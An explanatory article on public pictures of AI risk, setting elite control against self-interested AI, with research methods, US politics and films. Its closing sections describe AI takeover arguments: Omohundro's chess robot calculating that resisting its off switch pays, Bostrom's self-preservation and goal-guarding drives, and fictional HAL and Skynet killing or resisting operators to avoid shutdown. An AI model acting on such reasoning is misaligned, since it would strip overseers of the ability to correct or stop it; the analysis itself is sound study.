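# AI as a tool of elites or as a self-interested agent: popular pictures of AI and public opinion on its risks

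## Mental models of AI and how they are studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing or recognising faces. People who consider AI dangerous often picture it in one of two ways. In the elite-control view, AI is a tool that a powerful few use for their own gain at others' expense. In the self-interested-AI view, AI is an agent that pursues its own ends, which may conflict with people's. People who hold this second view may have in mind an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people gain decisive control over the world. Some consider a takeover an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Psychologists, political scientists and media scholars study how common such pictures are, where they come from and how they affect support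 for regulation.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the two pictures. An insurance company closes its call centre, dismisses 200 people, including Marta and Joe, and has an AI system answer the phones. Marta thinks the owners wanted to cut the wage bill and would have hired a contractor abroad if that had been cheaper. Joe thinks machines are pushing people out, from the phones this year and from the claims desk next year, and that one day nobody in the building will be able to overrule them. He holds the self-interested-AI view if he supposes that the system has aims and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but not if he means only that software now does the job.

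The communication scholar Robert Entman writes in *Framing* (1993) that a way of presenting an issue can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Marta and Joe both see a problem, but their accounts differ on nearly everything else in Entman's list.

| | Elite-control view | Self-interested-AI view |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Owners, executives, governments | The AI system |
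| From what motive | Profit, or power over other people | Ends of its own, which its makers may not have chosen |
| Who is at risk | Workers, customers, citizens | People in general, the owners included |
| Who could stop it | Voters, unions, courts and regulators, by curbing the owners | Whoever builds or runs the system, while they still control it |

If the company passed to new owners who cared about their staff, the danger Marta fears would shrink. The danger Joe fears would stay the same, since kind owners can lose control of a machine as easily as greedy ones. Marta fears a system that does exactly what its owner orders, while Joe would find such a system reassuring.

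One person can nevertheless hold both pictures. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One interviewee, called Paul, put all the blame on people: "Not the AI, but the person who gave the order." Another, Raymond, worried about the damage an ill-meaning person could do with obedient tools, and wanted AI that could refuse an order. In the same year he mocked the plan to invent something more powerful than humans and then enslave it, and expected that to end badly. These fears are compatible, but a remedy for one can worsen the other. AI that can refuse orders protects people from a bad owner, but its owner may also fail to stop it.

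### Mental models, narratives, framing and mindsets

Marta and Joe each have a mental model of AI. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a thing is, what drives it and what it will do. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning in a 1983 book. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to that theory, compares a model to a stick figure, which keeps the structure of a body but leaves out the fingers. According to the theory, reasoning gets harder as the number of alternative models grows, and people easily overlook a possibility. That would help explain why Marta, who has a good account of the owners, may never ask what the system itself might do.

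Jones, Ross and colleagues (2011), in their review *Mental models*, stress that mental models come from each person's own experience and understanding. Two people can therefore have different ones, and a single person has many at once. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish general models, such as one of "AI", from specific ones, such as one of ChatGPT. Someone may therefore trust the chatbot on their phone and still fear AI in general.

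An opinion is a judgement, such as "the company should not have closed the call centre". Marta and Joe share that opinion but reach it from different models. A shareholder may share Marta's model, agreeing with her about who acted and why, but think the closure was an excellent decision. Researchers therefore cannot infer a person's model from their opinion, or the reverse.

Narratives, by contrast, exist outside anyone's head. A narrative is a story with actors, motives and an outcome, told in fiction, news or politics. A claim such as "AI threatens jobs" is not a narrative, because it has no characters or plot. The Packard Foundation's *Guiding Narrative Change* (2024), a guide for charitable funders, describes narratives as templates and individual stories as tellings of them. Its example is the "bootstraps" narrative, in which a person down on their luck works hard and succeeds. Many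 films and speeches tell this story with different characters. The machine that turns on its makers is another such template, and an old one. Pauketat and colleagues note that the first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which robots rebel against humanity.

An accurate report may still frame an issue, making some aspects stand out and others recede. If an insurer replaced 200 workers with AI to raise its profits, one newspaper could use the headline "Insurer cuts 200 jobs to lift profits" and another "AI takes 200 jobs". Both headlines would be true, but the first presents the insurer as the culprit and the second presents AI. Entman illustrates how much such choices matter with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people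 for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Given this description, 72 percent chose the first programme. When it was described instead as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

Cultural mindsets are harder to see. The term comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American research organisation that studies how people think about social issues, and means the shared, mostly unspoken assumptions from which people reason about an issue. The institute's *Fact Sheet* (2024) distinguishes mindsets from opinions. "People should exercise regularly" is an opinion, and beneath it lies the mindset of individualism, the assumption that each person's lot results from their own choices. Similarly, someone who takes it for granted that money makes the rules will find Marta's account obvious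 before reading anything about AI. FrameWorks has listed the mindsets that Americans bring to AI, but it does not sort people into camps by them. Its *Common Questions* page explains that the same person can draw on seemingly contradictory mindsets, and may think in terms of us against them about party politics but mutual dependence about public health.

### What each research method can show

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. *Waypoints on a journey of discovery*, the introduction to a collection of studies on people and their environment, notes that the tool a researcher chooses to elicit a model therefore affects the result. This also applies to mental models of AI, and is one reason why studies of the same public can seem to disagree.

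Researchers usually measure how common an opinion is with fixed-answer polls, which put the same question and the same possible answers to a sample of the population. If the sample is random, pollsters can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true share. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For a share of one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 7 with a subgroup of 200, so small differences between, say, young and old respondents are often due to chance.

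Many studies of AI opinion fall short of that ideal. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined how 112 of them found their respondents. Only 18 percent used random sampling of a kind that supports the calculation above, and 43 percent recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

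Question wording can distort survey results more than sampling does. Entman cites American surveys in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. On this account, most respondents answer from the considerations raised in the question. Some answer without having an opinion. Dreksler and colleagues mention that the polling company Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its lists, and that in 2022 some 12 percent of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. A "don't know" option lets such people avoid claiming an opinion, yet only 11 percent of the AI survey questions in the review's database had one. Dreksler and colleagues also warn of background noise in survey answers, since around 4 percent of respondents will say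 yes when asked whether lizard people control the world. A similar share for an outlandish belief about AI is weak evidence that anybody holds it.

Even with a well-drawn sample and a neutral question, a survey may not distinguish people who see AI as a tool of elites from those who see it as a self-interested agent, because both can answer yes when asked whether AI is a threat to society. Pollsters can make respondents choose between two statements, "the danger is the people who own AI" and "the danger is AI itself". The FrameWorks Institute's *Culture Change Project Methodology* (2026) recommends such forced choices for tracking which of two competing mindsets is becoming more common. However, respondents who fear both have to pick one. If pollsters let people rate each statement separately, they will identify people who hold both fears but learn less about which fear weighs more.

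Open-ended questions let respondents answer in their own words. Some researchers ask for a metaphor instead of an explanation because, as *From tools to thieves* (2025) argues, people often struggle to put their attitudes to a new technology into words. Such questions can reveal ideas that pollsters did not think to list, but researchers then have to interpret very short answers. A respondent who calls AI a thief, for example, may mean the machine or the company that built it. Counting unprompted mentions of a danger also underestimates how many people believe in it, since many who do not mention it would agree if asked.

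Interviews give people room to explain who they think is responsible and why, and an interviewer can follow up an ambiguous answer. Anthis and colleagues talked with most of their participants for 30 to 90 minutes, and interviewed some of them in both 2021 and 2023. A salesman they call Simon first described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", for which no one is fully accountable. Two years later he said that a computer is only as biased as the data that people put into it. A poll would have recorded only his choice of answer each time. But Anthis and colleagues found their participants through LinkedIn events about AI, and do not claim that the group is representative, even of AI professionals. Researchers can use interviews to establish that a way of thinking exists and how its parts fit together, but not how many people share it.

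A psychological scale is a set of statements on one theme. Respondents rate each statement, and researchers average the ratings to reduce the effect of any single wording. Pauketat and colleagues measured how harmful people think AI is with three statements, including "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", each rated from 1 to 7. To check that such statements belong together, researchers commonly compute Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers rise and fall together. Here it was .93. A high alpha is evidence that the statements measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is. For example, a respondent could agree strongly with the statement about future generations while thinking only of harm caused by AI's owners.

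Content analysis studies texts rather than people. Anthis and colleagues used software to map the themes in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts by looking for words that occur in similar contexts. One Twitter theme, which they labelled existential risk, included expressions such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". Researchers can use this method to see which narratives and frames are circulating and whether they are spreading, but they can learn little from it about readers. As Entman points out, a frame can appear in a text without influencing anyone's thinking.

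### Correlation and causation

If a survey found that people who watch many films about dangerous robots also fear AI more, the correlation alone would not show why. The films may have caused the fear, which would fit cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to media makes people see the world as the media show it. But people who already fear AI may choose such films, or remember them better when a pollster asks. A third factor may also cause both, such as a keen interest in technology, an anxious temperament or age.

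Dreksler and colleagues report a survey on entertainment media in which people who believed that the media depict AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a possible companion or as an apocalyptic robot. The media may have shaped these views, or people may have found the depictions realistic because they matched views those people already held. Researchers can compare people of the same age, education and interests to rule out those factors as explanations, but factors they did not measure could still explain the link. They can also question the same people twice to learn whether the viewing or the fear came first, though something else may still have caused both.

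In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly assigned groups different texts or questions. Random assignment spreads anxious people and film lovers roughly evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to what each group read. Pauketat and colleagues had 254 American adults read about Corion, an invented office assistant. One group read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and change its own goals, and the other read that it could do neither. The first group then rated AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ reliably in their support for banning advanced AI. The plausible range for that difference ran from a quarter of a point less support to 0.7 of a point more, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

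Random assignment shows that a text had an effect, but leaves some doubt about which part of the text caused it. In a further experiment, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as able or unable to sense and feel, without describing its independence. Participants who read that Corion could sense and feel also judged it more autonomous, by about 37 points out of 100. Similarly, a takeover story that a researcher writes to make AI look wilful might also make the companies behind it look reckless, and any change in opinion could come from either impression.

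The other limit of these experiments is their short duration. Participants read for a few minutes, then immediately answered questions about an assistant they had never heard of. Researchers can't randomly assign people to watch twenty years of films, so claims about long exposure rely on correlations, while experiments test whether a single brief exposure changes opinion at all.

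## The view that AI serves a powerful few

Marta blames the insurance company's owners for closing its call centre, and two United States senators share her concern about the people who control AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent on the American left, asks in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* who "will own and control that future", and fears that it will be a handful of billionaires. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). Despite the title, he focuses on the big technology companies rather than on the machines themselves, which Joe fears. He accuses the companies of wanting a "technocratic oligarchy", meaning rule by a small class of experts.

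People who hold this view expect AI to add much more to its owners' power than earlier tools did, even if it has no goals of its own. It can replace workers who might strike, and it can monitor citizens who might protest. Owners can then use the profits to influence the politicians who might regulate them. Each gain makes the next easier, so delay favours the owners. Hawley urges Americans to choose what kind of country AI will build "while it is still ours to make".

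### Ownership of computing power and models

Companies need enormous amounts of computing power to develop the most capable AI models. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders says that a $165 billion data centre in Texas, a project of OpenAI and the software company Oracle, will use as much electricity as 750,000 homes. Few companies can afford a project like this. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief rivals, each worth close to $1 trillion, and lists Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX as other developers. Nvidia makes the advanced chips that power their models.

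A few people make the major decisions inside these companies. Josh Marshall argues in Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* that "a very, very small number of individuals" lead the AI boom, and that AI has become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" decide everything for their own benefit. People who hold this view are not always precise about who these individuals are. The list in Sanders's earlier article includes Bill Gates and the investor Peter Thiel, who do not run any of the leading developers, but omits Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who do. His later article names Altman and Amodei.

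Sanders also disputes the owners' claim to their companies, which trained their models on books, songs, journalism and computer code by millions of people. In most cases, he says, they did so "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". He therefore wants a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The stock would go into a public fund like those that Norway and Alaska built from oil revenue. The government would also get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so it could block harmful decisions.

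OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI's version, as Sanders quotes it, would give every citizen a share in the growth that AI brings. Sanders wants votes as well as money, because a yearly payment makes people richer without giving them any say. However, the votes in his plan would go to the federal government, and Sanders himself says the current president strongly supports the "big tech oligarchs".

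The American journalist Karen Hao argues that AI companies draw their wealth from people far away. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she likens the companies to colonial empires, which "seized and extracted resources that were not their own" and exploited the labour of the people they ruled. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she says that calling poorer countries "data rich" makes it easier to take their data, minerals and labour.

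One of Hao's best-known examples was wrong. As Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) recounts, her book put the water needs of one planned Google site in Chile at a thousand times those of a city of 88,000 people. The true figure was about 3 percent of the municipal supply. The mistake damages her case on water but not her argument about data and labour.

### Replacing workers and their bargaining power

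Sanders said of the richest people on Earth, "What they want to do is replace human workers," at a press conference with union leaders (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, complained there that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits". A report from Sanders's staff in October 2025 found that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including 89 percent of fast-food workers and 40 percent of registered nurses. These are estimates of what machines could do, and employers may not replace every worker they could.

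People who hold this view worry more deeply about workers losing bargaining power than about job losses, which alone would not put a few people in charge of everyone else. Marta's call centre illustrates the concern. When 200 people answered the phones, they could stop the service by walking out, so the owners had to take their demands seriously. Once an AI system answers the phones, a picket by former staff will not delay any calls. If the same thing happens in most workplaces, workers will lose their main way of putting pressure on employers and much of their political influence.

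Amodei, who runs one of the companies in question, has expressed this worry himself. Blaze Media quotes him as saying that the balance of power in a democracy "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Sanders reasons similarly about war. He says governments hesitate to fight partly because voters dislike seeing soldiers killed, and asks whether leaders would fight more readily with robots.

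The AI company co-founder who wrote the Blaze Media article distrusted the more dramatic forecasts. Altman and Amodei profit from such forecasts, since investors will pay more for a company they expect to take over the world's labour. He thought it very unlikely that AI would take all the jobs within three to five years. Yet his own company had stopped hiring programmers below the most senior level, because AI tools were doing the work of entire junior teams. Workers can lose bargaining power long before AI takes all the jobs, because an employer who could replace half the staff is in a stronger position to negotiate with the other half.

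### Surveillance

Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, predicted a society in which AI constantly records what people do and "citizens will be on their best behavior". Sanders quotes the remark as a warning and asks whether the owners of AI will be able to see every phone call, email and search. Cameras and phone records are old, but no government could afford enough people to go through them all and listen to everybody, a limit that AI could remove.

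Hawley is more concerned with what companies do with the information. In a speech reported in The Daily Signal's *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, he said that social media platforms "monitor and record our every click", and that companies sell people's attention over and over without their consent. Hawley was describing an existing business, but neither senator shows that AI's owners already watch citizens on the scale that Ellison forecast.

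### Money in elections

People who hold this view can point to the AI industry's political donations in the 2026 US midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Spending on races for Congress was lower, at $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

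Two networks did most of this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

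Meta set up its own committees, putting $45 million into one that fights state AI laws and $65 million into two more, one for each party, as Axios reported in *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Musk contributed more than $445 million for Republican campaigns, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*. But Musk also has rocket and car businesses, so it would be misleading to count all of that as AI money.

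The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Before the vote, the writer Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the super PACs were "sending a message to other candidates" about what happens to people who take a side. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

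They did no better in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races supported candidates who lost, though their committees did very well in races their candidates were always going to win. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

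Brockman, one of the largest donors, also changed course. He and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but he decided not to pay the full amount, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees, who still had the leverage that Marta and her colleagues had lost.

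These results are good evidence that a few rich people tried to choose the legislators who will regulate them, but poor evidence that they succeeded. People who hold this view can reply that companies don't need to win elections to have influence. Hawley cites his bill to punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 0, and he says the pressure against a floor vote shows which companies hold power. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies also gained influence over policy by donating to President Trump's inauguration. This claim is harder to establish, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, and the administration might have favoured the industry without the donations.

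### The left's version and the right's

Sanders and Hawley accuse nearly the same people but disagree about what those people are taking. Sanders talks mostly about income, ownership and democratic control. His fund would make direct payments to Americans, and *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) gives the proposed amount as $1,000 a year. Hawley rejects a basic income because he sees work as a calling that supports a family and gives a person independence. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem," he writes. He wants the government to help workers adapt, and he wants companies to supply their own power for data centres so household bills do not rise.

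Unions side with Sanders in this argument but with a different emphasis. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said that workers are not against technology. "What we are is anti-greed," she told an audience, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. The senators and union leaders defend American workers and families. Hao extends this concern to people in poorer countries who supply the industry with labour and materials.

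Critics on the right draw far more on religion and ideas about human nature. In a September 2025 speech that his office summarises in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), Hawley attacked transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits with technology. He considers it a creed of people who despise the common man and want to rule in his place. His worst case is a caste system in which genetically perfected humans govern everyone else. Like Sanders, Hawley objects to billionaires' wealth and power, but he also objects to what he thinks they believe.

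Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House and now hosts the *War Room* programme, also uses the left's word "oligarchs" for these men. When the organisers of Trump's second inauguration moved it indoors because of the cold, he guessed that they had done so "because the oligarchs are there", as Inskeep (2025) recounts in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*. But he denies that they belong to the right. In an interview quoted in Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*, he called Andreessen and his peers "progressive leftists" who had changed sides on the night that Trump won. Sanders, by contrast, describes the same class of men as Trump's clients.

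Neither version has won over its own party's leaders. A White House correspondent told Bannon in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention. One, led by Andreessen, wanted faster AI development, and the other three had united against it, according to *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026). In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026), Democratic strategists complained that their party's leaders were reluctant to take on the industry, and some feared that Hawley would do so first.

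Sanders and Bannon also hold the self-interested-AI view, at least in part. Bannon told Blaze Media, "We are summoning the demon," which its writer took to mean a superhuman intelligence without morals. Sanders has introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His other main proposal, public ownership, addresses a different fear. It would give citizens a say in what the companies do with their systems, but owning half the shares in OpenAI would do little to protect them from a system that OpenAI could not control.

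### In film and television

The picture of a machine that serves a ruler is nearly a century old in film. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), a robot is dangerous because of the men who give it orders. The master of a city lives high above the workers who run its machines. He orders an inventor to give the robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, so that it can turn them away from her. The inventor has a grudge against the master and uses the robot to ruin him instead.

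Later films replaced the ruler with a company. In *Alien* (1979), a spaceship's android follows secret orders from its corporate owner to bring home a deadly creature, even if the crew die. The company in *RoboCop* (1987) gives its cyborg policeman a hidden rule that stops him from arresting its executives. *Ex Machina* (2014) combines this picture with that of AI as a self-interested agent. The founder of a search company builds an android using data taken from his users' phones, and the android escapes after helping to kill him.

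Technology founders are now familiar villains in film and television. In the television film *Mountainhead* (2025), three technology billionaires and their less wealthy host stay in a mountain house while fake videos set off violence around the world. The videos are made with AI tools on a platform that one of the billionaires owns. In the series *Alien: Earth* (2025), five corporations govern the planet, and the young head of one of them moves the minds of dying children into artificial bodies. Rather than a story like these, Sanders mentions *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer rebels against the crew.

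### Replies to the view

Critics of this view point out that ordinary people can use AI too, often for free. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, and OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A dismissed call-centre worker can use it to draft a complaint against her former employer. Some developers also publish models that people can download and run on their own computers. The Blaze Media writer hopes these will spread power among many people and countries. Such models also address the fear of surveillance, because a company cannot read conversations that never leave the user's computer.

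People who hold this view answer that using a product doesn't give someone control over it. Axios describes a hierarchy in which most people use AI for simple searches, some pay for better versions, and a small group of insiders tests systems that others only read about. Anthropic allowed only a few trusted organisations to use Mythos, a more powerful relative of its public model Fable. Even equal access would not restore workers' bargaining power. The call-centre worker may have the same chatbot as her former employer, but the employer owns the phone lines and customer accounts and no longer needs her.

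A better objection is that the powerful few compete with each other and may not act together at all. Several companies sell rival models, and the United States and China are competing for the lead. The Blaze Media writer observes that critics lump together men who are feuding bitterly in public, and that Andreessen and Thiel consider themselves opponents of Big Tech. The fight over Bores is also evidence against a united ruling group, since donors from one part of the industry spent millions to defeat him and donors from another spent nearly twice as much to elect him.

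However, competition between owners does not return power to workers or voters, even if it may stop any one owner from ruling alone. The argument about labour still applies when owners compete, because a company that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may lose customers to them. Competition can therefore speed up the replacement of workers. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Rival super PACs may also do little to reassure voters if both depend on AI money. Campaign Legal Center counts OpenAI and Anthropic within the same "incredibly small group", although their allies want different laws.

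The most hopeful reply from critics of this view is that earlier machines also made their owners rich and put people out of work, yet most people eventually lived better because of them. In a clip that The Intercept (2026) played before an interview with Hao, a technology executive says people have used each rise in productivity to spend more time on culture, relationships and enjoying life, and predicts that superintelligence will speed this up. James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, mocks Hawley's 2025 speech for treating the AI revolution as mostly a "transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites".

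Hawley accepts that automation may create opportunities elsewhere in the economy, but calls this "cold comfort" to people who cannot follow the investment to a new region or industry. "Where exactly are the new jobs supposed to come from?" he asked in the speech, reported by UnHerd (2025). "Sweeping floors in data centers?" The gains from past technologies did not always spread on their own. According to Axios, nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity by 1930, but only about 10 percent of farms did, because power companies saw little profit in long rural lines. Years of federal loans closed the gap.

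Amodei's remark about leverage explains why people who hold this view doubt that the pattern will repeat. Owners of earlier machines still needed large numbers of people to run them, and those people could strike for higher wages and vote for governments that taxed profits. If owners need far fewer workers because of AI, the gains could still spread through taxes or a public fund like the one Sanders proposes, but the public would have to secure those measures through votes alone. If AI creates as much work as it removes, the historical comparison holds and this part of the elite-control argument fails.

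## The view that AI pursues ends of its own

Joe fears that one day nobody in the building will be able to overrule the machines, and he would still fear this if the machines had better owners. People who share his fear tend to imagine an AI takeover in one of two ways. In the version familiar from films, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate or despise people, and attacks them. In a version that some AI researchers defend, a capable system has a goal, perhaps a dull one, and people are an obstacle to it. This system doesn't need to hate people or even be conscious.

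An objection to one version may not apply to the other. Someone who is sure that software cannot feel hatred has a good reason to dismiss the film version, but not the researchers' version, which does not depend on AI hating anyone.

### The rogue machine in fiction

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", the robots revolt only after they have acquired something like human feelings. The play begins as a story about owners, whose island factory makes artificial workers and sells them worldwide as cheap labour. Helena, a visitor, pities the robots and persuades one of the scientists to make them more like people. Some of the altered robots begin to resent their makers, and one of them, Radius, tells her that he wants to be master over people. The robots then kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

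Later writers gave machines more extreme feelings. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a military computer wipes out humanity but, out of pure hatred, keeps five people alive for more than a century to torture them.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a different kind of villain because it bears the crew no grudge. After HAL reports a fault that the crew cannot find, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other back into the ship, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. When the surviving astronaut shuts it down, HAL says that it is afraid. The American defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) goes further. It joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules the world to prevent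 war, which is roughly what its makers built it to do.

*The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel combine the film version of AI takeover with the researchers' version. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a defence network, came to see all people as a threat, not only the enemy. According to the sequel, Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and it responded by starting a nuclear war. Skynet's self-awareness belongs to the film version, but its resistance to being switched off is also central to the researchers' argument.

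### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or from logical rules. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of this kind will share certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

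His standard example is a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to play as many games as possible, and which always picks the plan with the highest expected number. Its owner intends to unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it will play no more games. If it tries to disable the switch, it has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and playing another 10,000 games. The expected number from trying is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the robot resists, even though nobody gave it a wish to live and it need not feel anything about being unplugged.

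The owner could try to fix the goal by deducting points for resistance. If the penalty is worth c games, the robot resists only when p × N is greater than c, where p is its chance of success and N is the number of games it would gain. A penalty of 500 games would stop the robot above. But if the robot gets better at outwitting its owner and its chance of success rises to 20 percent, its expected gain is 2,000 games and it resists again. A safeguard that works on a weak system may therefore fail on a stronger one. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says he has seen no evidence that safe goals are extremely hard to create, but warns that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

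The off switch is only one source of conflict. Extra computing power would help the robot play better chess, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines and copy itself onto them. It also has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to play draughts, because it would then play less chess. In the transcript of his Memphis lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

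In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. It is his reply to the natural objection that a machine clever enough to do all this would also be wise enough to see that chess is not worth it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and a system could have enormous skill while caring only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, he argues, a system could be very good at achieving its goals without grasping those truths.

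Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, generalises Omohundro's drives. He argues that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He considers survival less basic than keeping the goal for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided the others keep pursuing the same goal.

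Modest goals do not necessarily remove the danger. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32, as long as each check made success slightly more certain and it had no better use for its time. It would stop only if using the extra resources carried a penalty or some other aim competed for them.

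Bostrom claims only that these intermediate goals are likely for many systems in many situations. A system that cannot easily gain resources might have little reason to pursue them, and one with powerful rivals might be unable to expand. The argument is therefore strongest for a system far more capable than everyone around it. Such a system might also behave well for a long time because cooperating with people served its goal. But if a system meant to calculate digits of pi could calculate more by destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn". People who accept this step are therefore not very reassured by years of good behaviour.

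Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draw the bleakest conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Omohundro's robot had the goal its makers chose, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to fail even at that, because they train modern AI instead of writing its aims line by line. On the book's website, the page *Instrumental Convergence* adds that a superintelligent AI would prefer to have no rivals, since it would have to share the universe's resources with them. It might therefore act before people could build a competitor.

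This view does not require AI to be malicious. Prometheus Root's page on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's prediction of AIs that "will not hate us" but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences". MIRI puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene, a figure that reflects its research leaders' judgement. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments give a reason to expect conflict but do not yield a probability.

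### Researchers' quarrel with the films

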